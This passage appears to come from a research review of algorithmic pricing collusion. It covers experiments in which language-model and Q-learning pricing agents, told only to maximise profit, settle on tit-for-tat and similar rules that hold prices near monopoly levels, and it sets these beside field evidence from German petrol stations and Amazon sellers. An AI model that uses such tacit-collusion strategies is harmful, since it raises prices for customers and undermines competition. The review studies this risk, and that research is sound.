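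The researchers tested whether the help worked only when both sellers had it by matching each participant's first rule with the rules of people who had received no help. In these matches, the one-click rule raised the average price by 0.63, compared with 1.85 when both sellers had the option. Much of its effect therefore came from giving competitors the same suggestion.

Average prices did not rise from round to round in any group, although participants had four chances to revise their rules. In the monopoly theorem, profits ratchet upwards as sellers revise. Four revisions may be too few for that to happen, but many participants were also far from optimising. In the first round, those in the neutral-chatbot group who had not consulted the chatbot earned only about half of what the best reply to their rival's rule would have earned.

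### The rules language models chose

Hillenbrand and colleagues then gave the dashboard choices to three open-weight language models: Llama 3.3 (December 2024), Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 (both February 2026). They told the models to maximise their own average profit and did not warn them about price wars. The two newer models played both with and without their reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. For each version, fifty pairs of identical copies played five rounds.

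Llama charged less than the 3.43 that people reached without help. The more advanced models charged significantly more than that, and GLM-5 with reasoning reached the highest prices, above the 5.28 that people reached with the one-click rule. The choice of rules explains this ranking. Most models came to favour tit-for-tat-type rules with high starting prices, and the reasoning versions did so most consistently. The versions without reasoning chose undercutting rules more often.

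The gap is clearest in a separate set of 75 pairs that covered every combination of the five versions. Their average price was 3.55, close to that of people without help. The 15 pairs in which both models used reasoning averaged 5.20, so the other 60 averaged about 3.14. One model without reasoning was therefore often enough to keep prices low. This fits the worked example, where a single undercutting rule lowers the average to 3.28 even against tit-for-tat.

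A price of 5.20 gives a collusion index of only 0.40. Reasoning models often found the rule central to the monopoly theorem, but pairs of them did not reliably reach the monopoly price.

A dashboard also makes the task easier than it may be in a firm, where a manager describes a goal and somebody else writes the program. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors* (Ershov and Lyons, 2025) examines how human contractors and language models develop pricing algorithms from a manager's general instructions. Lamba and Zhuk proved their theorem only for rules without memory, and a programmer who is free to write anything can give the program a memory.

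### What a reviser knows about its rival

This experiment fully meets two of the theorem's premises. The sellers are identical, and no one can change a rule during a round. Reactions are fairly fast, although prices charged before the outcome settles count towards profit.

In the theorem, a seller knows its rival's whole rule when it revises its own. The largest departure here is that it sees only the price record, which shows how the rival responded to prices that occurred. Suppose both sellers always charge 2, and A switches to tit-for-tat with a starting price of 2. The next record will again show fifty periods at 2, so B can't tell that A's rule has changed, even though B could now earn 5 per period by charging 10.

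A could start at 10 to make the change visible, which would cost it one or two units of profit over the whole round. The record would then show a 10 followed by a long run of 2s, but the rule "start at 10, then always charge 2" produces the same record.

Both participants also revise their rules at the same time, so a seller that knew its rival's last rule would still have to guess the next one. The participants remember every earlier round, whereas the theorem's sellers respond only to the current rule.

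A modified experiment could close most of this gap. Both sellers would start with the rule "always charge 2". At random intervals, one of them would see the other's complete rule and could change its own while the other's stayed fixed. Nobody would know which revision was the last, and only prices after they had settled would count towards profit. One comparison group would see only the price record, as in the original experiment. Another could test a few prices against the rival's rule before choosing.

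If prices rose only when sellers could see or test the rival's rule, hidden rules would explain much of the shortfall. If prices stayed low even when sellers could do this, the likely cause would be a lack of foresight. The first revision would help distinguish the two explanations, because a seller with foresight should switch from "always charge 2" to tit-for-tat even though the switch earns nothing at first. Language models would be especially useful participants because the experimenter could start a new conversation at each revision and show the model only the rival's current rule. This would remove the history that the theorem assumes sellers ignore.

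A learned agent can sometimes work out a hidden rule by itself, provided that the rule stays put. Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, a preliminary paper, placed a Q-learning agent in the logit duopoly against a seller with a fixed rule. The table gives the prices at which they settled, converted from Xu's price grid, and the profits that follow from them:

| Fixed seller's rule | Learner's price | Fixed seller's price | Learner's profit | Fixed seller's profit |
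|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable reply to the learner's last price | 1.70 | 1.58 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Undercut the learner's last price by one step | 1.81 | 1.77 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Monopoly price if the learner just charged it, otherwise the competitive price | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

When both sellers used either of the first two rules, they had charged 1.47 and earned 0.223 each. The learner found that the fixed seller would follow its price increases, so it raised its price, much as a reviser in the theorem does against tit-for-tat. It did not need to know the rule in advance, but it did need a great many trials during which the rule stayed the same.

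With the first two rules, the fixed seller gained more than the learner without changing its own rule. When it later switched to Q-learning too, it still tended to charge less and earn more than the first adopter. Against the most-profitable-reply rule, however, a seller that adopted Q-learning too early did worse than if it had kept its old rule. Each firm may therefore prefer to let the other adopt first.

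### Adopting or overriding a colluding agent

Sellers have to decide to use a pricing agent, even when it would raise both their profits. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let 300 people make this decision in a laboratory. Two sellers offered an identical product at a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if it charged no more than 4. After each period, the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing. Participants played five such games, with a new rival each time.

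The agent used Q-learning and had already finished training against other agents. It followed a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged the monopoly price of 4 as long as both sellers did, switched to 1 if either seller departed from that price, and returned to 4 only after both had charged 1 in the same period. Participants practised against it and received figures on its past performance.

One group had no access to the agent. Participants in another could hand over all their pricing for a whole game, and those in a third could receive the agent's recommendations and override them at any time:

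| | No agent | Full handover | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption | None | 53% | 82% |
| Market price in the first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Market price in the fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Adoption in individual games ranged from 45 to 86 per cent, and it declined with experience in both groups. At first, the agent raised prices when people gave it full control. By the fifth game, prices were highest among people who had never had an agent.

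This happened even though adopting the agent was more profitable on average, whatever the rival did. In the full-handover group, a seller whose rival adopted earned 120 per period if it also adopted and 95 if it didn't. If the rival didn't adopt, the seller earned 57 with the agent and 50 without it.

In 35 per cent of the markets with one adopter, the seller who kept control of its prices attacked the agent by repeatedly charging 3, which won all the customers, and then charging 1 to end the punishment. The attacker earned 180 and then 30, an average of 105 per period, when charging 4 throughout would have earned 120. The adopter earned nothing in one period and 30 in the next, and so had reason to regret its choice. Normann and colleagues attribute the attacks to a wish to beat the other seller, since participants had practised against the agent and knew that they would earn more by cooperating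 with it.

Overriding the agent lowered prices even more. When both sellers adopted the agent, the price was always 4 if they could not override it and averaged about 2.5 if they could. After a price cut, the agent recommended charging 1, but participants often charged more, perhaps to restore high prices. The agent kept recommending 1 until both sellers had charged it in the same period, and some of these punishments lasted 21 periods.

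The two groups of adopters may have differed, since many more people adopted the agent when they could override it. Still, the gap between 4 and 2.5 is strong evidence that the theorem's third premise matters. Rules support high prices more reliably when their owners can't interfere between revisions.

### When one seller leaves the agents

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyses what happens to colluding agents when a person takes over one seller's pricing. The market has N sellers with no costs, and one customer per period who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheapest seller. The agents begin in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at a price of 1. The person then prices in any way that satisfies the no-regret guarantee.

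Suppose the seller with the lowest profit leaves. The sellers can't earn more than 1 between them, so this one was earning at most 1/N. Since the agents were in equilibrium, it can't gain by leaving either, and it still earns at most about 1/N afterwards. By the no-regret guarantee, no fixed price p would have earned it more than that. The other sellers can therefore all be charging more than p in at most a fraction 1/(Np) of periods. Adding this up over all prices between 0 and 1 gives

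average market price ≤ (1 + ln N)/N.

Collina and colleagues also constructed an equilibrium that attains this limit, so it can't be lowered:

| Number of sellers | Highest possible average price after the departure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

A single departure can thus break collusion in a large market but may hardly affect a duopoly. The price falls at a similar rate with N if the departing seller earned no more than the median. It may not fall at all if the most profitable seller departs. That seller may already have been charging just under 1 while the others kept each other at 1 through threats, and it can keep undercutting them.

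If M sellers leave, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the remaining agents do. The bound is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The result for a single departure assumes that the remaining agents keep their earlier strategies. If they form a new equilibrium, knowing who left and how that seller now sets its prices, the market price can be close to 1 with any number of sellers. This is because the old equilibrium had to limit what a seller could earn by leaving, and once the seller has left, the others no longer need to deter it. Fixed agents are therefore fragile here in a way that agents revised by their owners might not be. The reverse happened in the laboratory when people could override their agents.

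### Exploiting a fixed agent

The objection that firms would exploit a rival's colluding agent instead of using one themselves is more serious for some rules than for others. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' market, the best way to exploit tit-for-tat is to start one step below its starting price and then charge that starting price in every later period, which gains less than 1 per cent.

Win-stay, lose-shift is less secure. A rival that always charges the low price against the two-price version earns the undercutting profit and the competitive profit in alternate periods. This is better than cooperating if the two profits add up to more than twice the monopoly profit. In the two-price logit market they add up to 0.59, while twice the monopoly profit is 0.67, so the rival does better by cooperating. With profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1, as in the earlier example of the monopoly theorem, the rival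 earns the same either way, and a somewhat larger gain from undercutting would make always charging the low price more profitable.

Trained agents rarely play exact best responses to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* reports 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents with an average collusion index of 0.67. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have gained by switching to its best response. That count doesn't show how large the gains were, but the gains available to Calvano and colleagues' agents were tiny on average. A firm would hardly change its software for a gain that small.

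*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) tested the objection more directly. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang trained agents, calculated the best response to each, and measured how both sides fared. Some Q-learning agents kept colluding even with a best-responding rival. Agents trained with UCB colluded with their training partners, but a best-responding rival could often exploit them.

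Luo and colleagues then treated the choice of agent as a game in which each seller picks a type of trained agent and a way of updating it during play, without knowing which rival it will face. When the sellers had equal costs, the game had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices for each of the three methods tested: Q-learning, UCB and language models. Rational firms could therefore choose colluding agents, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. But collusion among the Q-learning agents weakened when the market lasted for fewer periods or when the agents started with pessimistic estimates of future profit.

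Updating is important because a fixed agent may do poorly against an agent it did not train with. Two Q-learning agents that had trained separately sometimes earned less than the competitive profit when neither could adapt. An owner that lets its agent adapt reduces this risk, but the monopoly theorem requires that its rival be able to count on a fixed rule.

How fast an agent adapts can be a strategic choice. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), two agents start with a high probability of charging the high price and gradually learn to charge the low one. They use no threats and always end at the competitive price. Their owners choose only the speed of learning, and care about the profit they earn while the agents learn.

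In the paper's example, each seller earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the lower-priced seller earns 9 and the other earns −3. A seller therefore gains 1 by switching to the low price when its rival charges the high price, and 2 when its rival charges the low price. The sooner one agent lowers its price, the faster the other learns to do the same. If both start with a 90 per cent chance of charging the high price and the rival learns at speed 1, a seller does best by learning at a speed of about 0.91.

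Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, in some markets of this kind, both owners choose limited learning speeds in equilibrium, which prolongs the period of high prices. If switching to the low price gains at least as much against a high-priced rival as against a low-priced one, each owner always wants to learn faster. In the two-price logit market, the switch gains less against a high-priced rival (0.031) than against a low-priced one (0.105), so slow learning might be profitable there too. However, the theorem also requires the gain from facing a high-priced rival to be large enough.

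## More sellers and unlike agents

The monopoly theorem assumes a market with two similar sellers. Lamba and Zhuk left larger markets to future work in their 2022 paper. Most experiments with learned agents also use only two sellers, both running the same program. Many real markets have more than two sellers, and competitors may buy their software from different companies.

### What a third and fourth seller change

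With four sellers in the logit market, the competitive price falls from 1.47 to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises from 1.93 to 2.05. Each seller earns 0.20 if all charge the monopoly price. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its term in the demand formula is e^((2 − 1.50)/0.25) = 7.39, compared with 0.81 for each rival and 1 for buying nothing. Its share of customers is therefore 7.39/(7.39 + 3 × 0.81 + 1), or 68 per cent, and its profit is 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34. Each rival's profit drops to 0.08, the same as under competition. Lee, whose experiment uses this market, reports the same figures.

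The cut gains 0.14, while one later period at the competitive price costs the seller only about 0.12. One period of punishment is enough to deter price cuts in the duopoly, but four sellers need two. The last column below gives the lowest discount factor at which a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
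| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 |

Even with five sellers, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price is far below the 0.95 that most experiments use. If five patient agents fail to hold that price, the temptation to undercut can't fully explain the failure. The agents also have to settle on one price and respond consistently to price cuts, without exchanging messages.

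Tit-for-tat is ambiguous with three or more sellers, because "match the rival" could mean matching the cheapest rival or the most expensive. If everyone matches the cheapest, sellers at the low price keep each other there, and nobody follows a seller that raises its price. Matching the most expensive lets a rise spread, but then nobody responds when one seller cuts its price. Neither problem arises if the others copy one leader, who copies the cheapest of them. The leader can then start a rise that all the others follow, and a cut by any seller spreads to the whole market in two steps. But identical sellers who cannot communicate have no obvious way to choose a leader.

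Learning also becomes harder with more sellers. A Q-learning agent with 15 prices and one period of memory needs a table of 3,375 entries against one rival and 759,375 against three. Calvano and colleagues still report that their result holds when the number of sellers changes. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, say collusion among reinforcement learners typically fails in larger markets. They find that a seller with a simple fixed rule can still raise prices in markets with up to five sellers. For two sellers, they argue that a fixed rule gives the learner a stable environment, whereas two learners exploring at once keep changing each other's environment.

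Human sellers also make large markets more competitive, at least once they have some experience. Werner (2025) mixed self-learning algorithms with human sellers. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition only if most sellers used an algorithm and the human sellers were inexperienced.

### Differences that hinder and differences that help

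A collusive arrangement has to suit every seller, so the least patient one can break it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this as the starting point for a simple model of two sellers with grim triggers. They then add unequal information. If a rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, a seller will refrain from cutting only if its discount factor is at least

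(gain from the cut) / (gain from the cut + ρ × loss per period of punishment).

The gain from the best price cut in the logit duopoly is 0.075 and the loss is 0.114. The threshold discount factor is 0.40 if the rival always notices the cut, 0.57 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. The better-informed seller therefore has the stronger temptation to cut, because its rival is less likely to notice.

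A difference between sellers can also help by making one of them the leader. Lee draws on an older theory of price leadership, including a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and co-authors in which some sellers hold the price up and the rest take it as given. The followers earn more than the leaders because they don't restrict their own sales. Leading can still be worthwhile if the alternative is a competitive price, but each seller would rather another did it. Differences in repricing speed can create a similar division of roles. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, retailers that repriced weekly charged about 30 per cent more for the same products than the fastest retailer.

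### Patience, data and algorithms

Keppo and colleagues tested their predictions in the logit market with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open-weight reasoning model. They gave the agents their costs and records of up to 100 past periods, but not the demand formula. They set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 into its prompt. They ran each kind of market ten times, and stopped each run after 1,000 periods, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

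They measured every price rise from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The last column of the table uses the correct competitive price for each number of sellers instead:

| Agents | Price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
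| One unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Language model and frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 2% |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learner | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three patient agents reached exactly the monopoly price for their market. Groups of four and five did worse, but the reported price rises of 11 and 3 per cent make their prices look more competitive than they were. The five-seller markets and the two with Q-learners never met the stopping condition, so their figures are averages of the lowest price in the final period, and the sellers' average prices were probably higher.

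Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiments tested only a vague preference for early profit, which had no effect on prices. When the two impatient agents were given an explicit discount factor of zero, the price fell to the competitive level, as it should if high prices depend on concern for the future.

The mixed pair does not fit the theory as well. If one seller ignores the future, grim triggers can't sustain any price above 1.47, yet the pair averaged 1.62. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. At those prices, the patient agent earns 0.26 and the impatient one 0.30, both above the competitive profit of 0.22. This looks more like one agent leading on price and the other following than like collusion sustained by a weakened threat of punishment.

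In the reported run with unequal data, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the better-informed agent settled at 1.55 after a long series of test cuts. The formula predicts this behaviour for a seller whose cuts go unnoticed.

Keppo and colleagues first trained the Q-learners against each other, then either froze them or let them keep learning. They think the pairing failed because Q-learners cannot interpret a language model's signals. A simpler possible explanation is that the Q-learners had not trained against a language model. Calvano's trained agents lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with unfamiliar Q-learners, and 1,000 periods is far too short for a Q-learner to adapt.

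In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, language model agents that saw only summaries of their own results took 71 to 72 per cent of all profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning methods. They did so by undercutting learners that were still experimenting with high prices. Prices were higher in these mixed pairings than when two summary agents competed, and customers kept 72 to 84 per cent of the gains from trade instead of 95 per cent.

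### Four models in one market

Lee's experiment, published in October 2026, varies the language model while giving every agent the same goal and information. The models are Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each its provider's cheapest at the time. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest available level. Four agents compete in the logit market, each with a table of the last 20 periods and its own short notes to itself. The 11 compositions consist of four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and measured the results over the last 50.

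The mixing effect below is the market's collusion index minus the average index of the single-model markets it combines. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 periods:

| Market | Average price | Collusion index | Mixing effect | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 14 |
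| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | +0.16 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | +0.25 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | +0.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | −0.19 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | −0.36 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | −0.15 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | −0.38 | 5 |

The GPT agents charged more than monopolists but earned less than competitive sellers. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most customers buy nothing. Their plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. In four Gemini runs, all four agents settled at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, even though each earned less than half the competitive profit.

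Mixing models did not significantly change the average index, which was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones. Mixing raised the index in markets that paired Gemini with one other model and lowered it in all the others. Lee attributes this to the agents' opening prices. Gemini always starts at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both usually lower their prices during the first 30 periods, and then they almost stop changing them. Prices therefore tend to settle at a higher level in a market with two Gemini agents, whereas a single Gemini agent among four is pulled down by its rivals. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for any single pair is weak because none of these mixing effects remains significant after the main correction for multiple tests. The fall in the market with one of each model is better supported because it was almost the same in two separate batches of runs.

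Gemini raised prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Gemini also earned less than Claude when the two shared a market. In a sense, Gemini still gained by leading, since its 0.59 is well above the 0.24 that four DeepSeek agents achieved by themselves.

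The followers kept their advantage because the leader rarely retaliated. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini cut its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude only 18 per cent. In the monopoly theorem, by contrast, the rival's program responds to every cut. Lee did not force any large cuts, and Gemini might have responded more strongly to a rival that dropped to 1.50. Still, the results give little reason to think that punishment kept these prices high.

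### Where the two experiments disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee concludes that differences alone don't weaken it. But they mostly studied different kinds of differences. Their work is most comparable on pairs of different language models, where they agree that a larger and a smaller model colluded about as well as two large ones. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose work Lee summarises, also found similar collusion in same-model and mixed pairs.

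The two papers also use different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the most collusive one, in which both agents are patient. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of the markets in which all the agents are alike. For a patient agent paired with an impatient one, Lee's baseline would be 1.64, the average of the prices for two patient agents (1.80) and two impatient ones (1.47). The mixed pair reached 1.62, so replacing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price, but the difference in patience had almost no effect of its own. The same check is impossible for unequal data because Keppo and colleagues did not run a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices.

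It also matters whether collusion is measured by price or by profit. Judged by price, Lee's four GPT agents would be the most collusive in the experiment. The same problem arises when Keppo and colleagues repeat their tests with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price, while a patient and an impatient agent charged 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count the lower price as weaker collusion. But the profit-based collusion index is only about 0.15 if both sellers charge 2.31 and 0.96 if both charge 2.00, so making one agent impatient probably raised the sellers' profits.

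The results on the number of sellers conflict more directly. Four of Keppo's agents reached 1.63, while four Claude agents in Lee's experiment reached 1.91, close to monopoly. Lee ran no smaller markets, so the experiment can't show how much a third or fourth seller reduces collusion, but it does show that some models can still collude with four sellers. Keppo's stopping condition also becomes harder to meet as sellers are added, since a single outlier breaks it. Lee chose not to stop runs early because a pilot showed that this would miss late price changes, more so for some models than for others.

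### Stronger models

Lee describes the tendency to collude as a property of the model, but it also depends on the prompt. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the cost of 1. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as providers update them. The GPT agents' drift, in particular, may be a weakness of a very small model that isn't reasoning about profit.

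*How language model agents reshape price competition* includes a few runs with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in the market where the cheapest seller serves everyone and customers pay up to 0.36. In two of these runs, one seller's agent saw the full record of past prices and the other's saw a summary that included its rival's prices. Without reasoning, both charged 0.36 in almost every period and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price was still 0.34, but the agent with the full record took 96 per cent of the profit. When two full-record agents reasoned, they took turns restoring a high price and undercutting it, and the price averaged 0.29. Reasoning seems to have made the agents better at exploiting a high price without making the market competitive, although each result comes from a single run.

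The same paper also reports results for larger markets run with Gemini 3 Flash. Three full-record agents averaged a price of 0.26, and four held the price at 0.36 from period 74 onwards. In three-seller markets that combined full-record agents with agents that received summaries and replied with probabilities, the price fell to between 0.112 and 0.118, close to the cost of 0.10. These are single runs too, but they suggest that differences in how sellers set up their agents can matter more than an extra seller.

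A leader can also give up its high price. When a full-record agent faced coin betting, a learning method that uses the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned, the learner priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent stopped pricing high, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. Lee's runs lasted only 200 periods, and a stronger model in Gemini's position might notice sooner that it was earning less than its followers. It could then stop leading, or it could retaliate, which would make the high price more like collusion in the strict sense. None of these experiments tests this with the strongest models now available, and no run with GPT-5.6 Terra had more than two sellers.

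## Pricing software in real markets

In an experiment, researchers choose the sellers' software and can inspect how it works. Economists who study real markets usually see only posted prices, and often have to infer from these prices which sellers use software.

### Simple rules and self-taught software

Most automated sellers in online retail use a *repricer*, a tool that changes prices by if-then rules that the seller picks from a menu. Amazon offers one to its sellers, as do companies such as BQool and Aura. The European Commission reported in 2017 that a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of those firms used pricing software. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite these figures and wrote in September 2026 that rule-based tools remain "vastly more prevalent" in online retail than AI tools. The study they cite for this comparison is from 2023. The faster retailers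 in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* also appeared to use rules based on their rivals' prices.

Some firms use pricing software that learns. Alibaba, for example, has used reinforcement learning to set prices on a large scale (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*). The broadest figures come from job advertisements. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched nearly all American online job posts for pricing jobs that required skills such as machine learning. These made up 0.12 per cent of pricing jobs in 2010, 1.61 per cent in 2021 and 1.34 per cent in early 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the share may now be higher.

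Language models have entered commercial pricing mainly as advisers. Hillenbrand and colleagues note that sellers can ask a chatbot for a pricing strategy and that some repricing tools also offer such advice. In that role, the model helps choose a rule but doesn't set each price. There seem to be no comparable figures for how many sellers use language models for advice or to set prices directly.

### Petrol stations in Germany

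The best-known field study covers German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. Machine-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated the software's effect on margins, meaning the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price.

The database doesn't record which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list four measures in a summary with the same title as the paper: how often the station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to oil prices and to the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent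 of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and used only this predicted adoption to estimate the effect on margins. This works if a brand's decision affects margins only through the software, and would fail if headquarters changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

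Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Assad and colleagues (2021), which used three signs of adoption, gives the timing for markets with two stations. The table shows the change in the average margin, which was 8.4 cents per litre where neither station had adopted:

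| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.0 cents | +0.6 cents |
| 7 to 12 months | +0.1 cents | +1.2 cents |
| More than a year | −0.1 cents | +3.9 cents |

Only the last figure for joint adoption is significant at the 5 per cent level, and it is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets.

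Once both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one answered the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about one day in ten. Afterward, it almost never did. But the stations became no quicker to follow a price increase. This pattern resembles the kinked demand curve in Maskin and Tirole's alternating game more than tit-for-tat. It can explain why high prices lasted, but not how the stations reached them.

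### What the delay could mean

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the software needed to learn tacit collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits hardly changed for the first 500,000 periods, which would take about a year or more if each period lasted a few minutes. Assad and colleagues also argue that software that had merely failed to learn to compete would have produced high margins at once and lower ones later. If the cause were the difference in speed that Brown and MacKay describe, margins should have risen when only one station adopted the software.

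The comparison with Calvano's agents is only approximate. Stations whose pricing frequency changed abruptly went from about six price changes a day to nine, and at that rate 500,000 changes would take about 150 years. But software can reconsider a price more often than it changes it, and developers say their commercial products train on past data before they start setting prices. The time these products take to learn may therefore be largely unrelated to the time an agent needs when it starts without any training.

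The evidence also does not fully rule out the other explanations. Hansen and colleagues' sellers misread demand because their price experiments moved together, and they can reach high prices gradually. The estimates for one adopter are too imprecise to exclude a modest speed effect, since the overall estimate is compatible with a rise of up to about 0.8 cents, or 9 per cent of the margin.

People can also take a long time to raise prices together. Assad and colleagues point out that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years. They cite this as a parallel, but it means a slow rise is not specific to software. Station managers might have spent the year learning to trust the software or adjusting its settings.

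A shared supplier is another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two copies of the same program might raise and lower prices together, or the supplier might use what it learns from one client to advise another. More than half of the adopters switched in the spring or summer of 2017, so if an update raised its users' prices in mid-2018, the delay would look much like a year of learning. The researchers could not observe which software any station used or whether that software learned.

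### Amazon sellers who reset their prices

Of the sellers studied in the field, those in Musolff's (2026) *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* most closely match the sellers in the monopoly theorem. They sell on Amazon, where several sellers may offer the same product and a "Buy Box" on the product's page draws most of the attention to one offer, usually the cheapest. If a rival undercuts a seller by 1 per cent, the seller can lose more than half its demand through the Buy Box.

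The analysis mainly concerns two kinds of pricing rule. One undercuts the cheapest rival down to a minimum price. The other, a *resetting* rule, does the same but jumps back to a high price once it reaches its minimum.

Automation initially made these markets more competitive. Sellers that started using a repricer lowered their prices by 17 per cent, and market prices fell by 10 per cent. Market prices didn't change on the day a seller switched on its repricer, but fell over the following two months. Resetting, by contrast, eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4 per cent when a seller adopted it in a market with fewer than six serious competitors.

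An example with the demand that Musolff uses for simulations shows why resetting works. Two sellers have no costs and take turns to set whole-number prices, and the cheaper one sells 20 − p units at price p. The monopoly price is 10, at which they would earn 50 each by sharing the market. One seller undercuts by 1. The other also undercuts by 1, but jumps to 16 whenever its next price would be 4 or lower:

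1. The resetter charges 16, and the undercutter replies with 15.
2. The resetter charges 14, the undercutter 13, and so on down to 5.
3. The resetter jumps back to 16, and the undercutter soon follows with 15.

The market price averages 9.6 over the cycle, almost the monopoly price. The undercutter earns about 50 per period and the resetter about 38. The resetter loses sales each time it raises its price, but it still earns much more than it would in a price war, which would leave both sellers with almost no profit.

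The undercutting rule serves the same purpose as tit-for-tat in the monopoly theorem, because it follows a price rise as reliably as a cut. In Lamba and Zhuk's example with logit demand, one seller kept its price at 8 and let its rival charge 7. On Amazon, a seller that did this would lose most of its customers, so it has to keep changing its price. Musolff finds that if customers care enough about differences between the products, relative to the size of each undercut, the seller that resets its price does better to stay near the monopoly price. In that case, the two models lead to much the same behaviour.

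They differ on where a whole market ends up. In Musolff's model, two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetters that choose their limits in equilibrium. Only a mixed pair cycles around the monopoly price. If a share s of sellers undercut, the rest reset, and sellers meet at random, the average price is

[1 − 2s(1 − s)] × cost + 2s(1 − s) × monopoly price.

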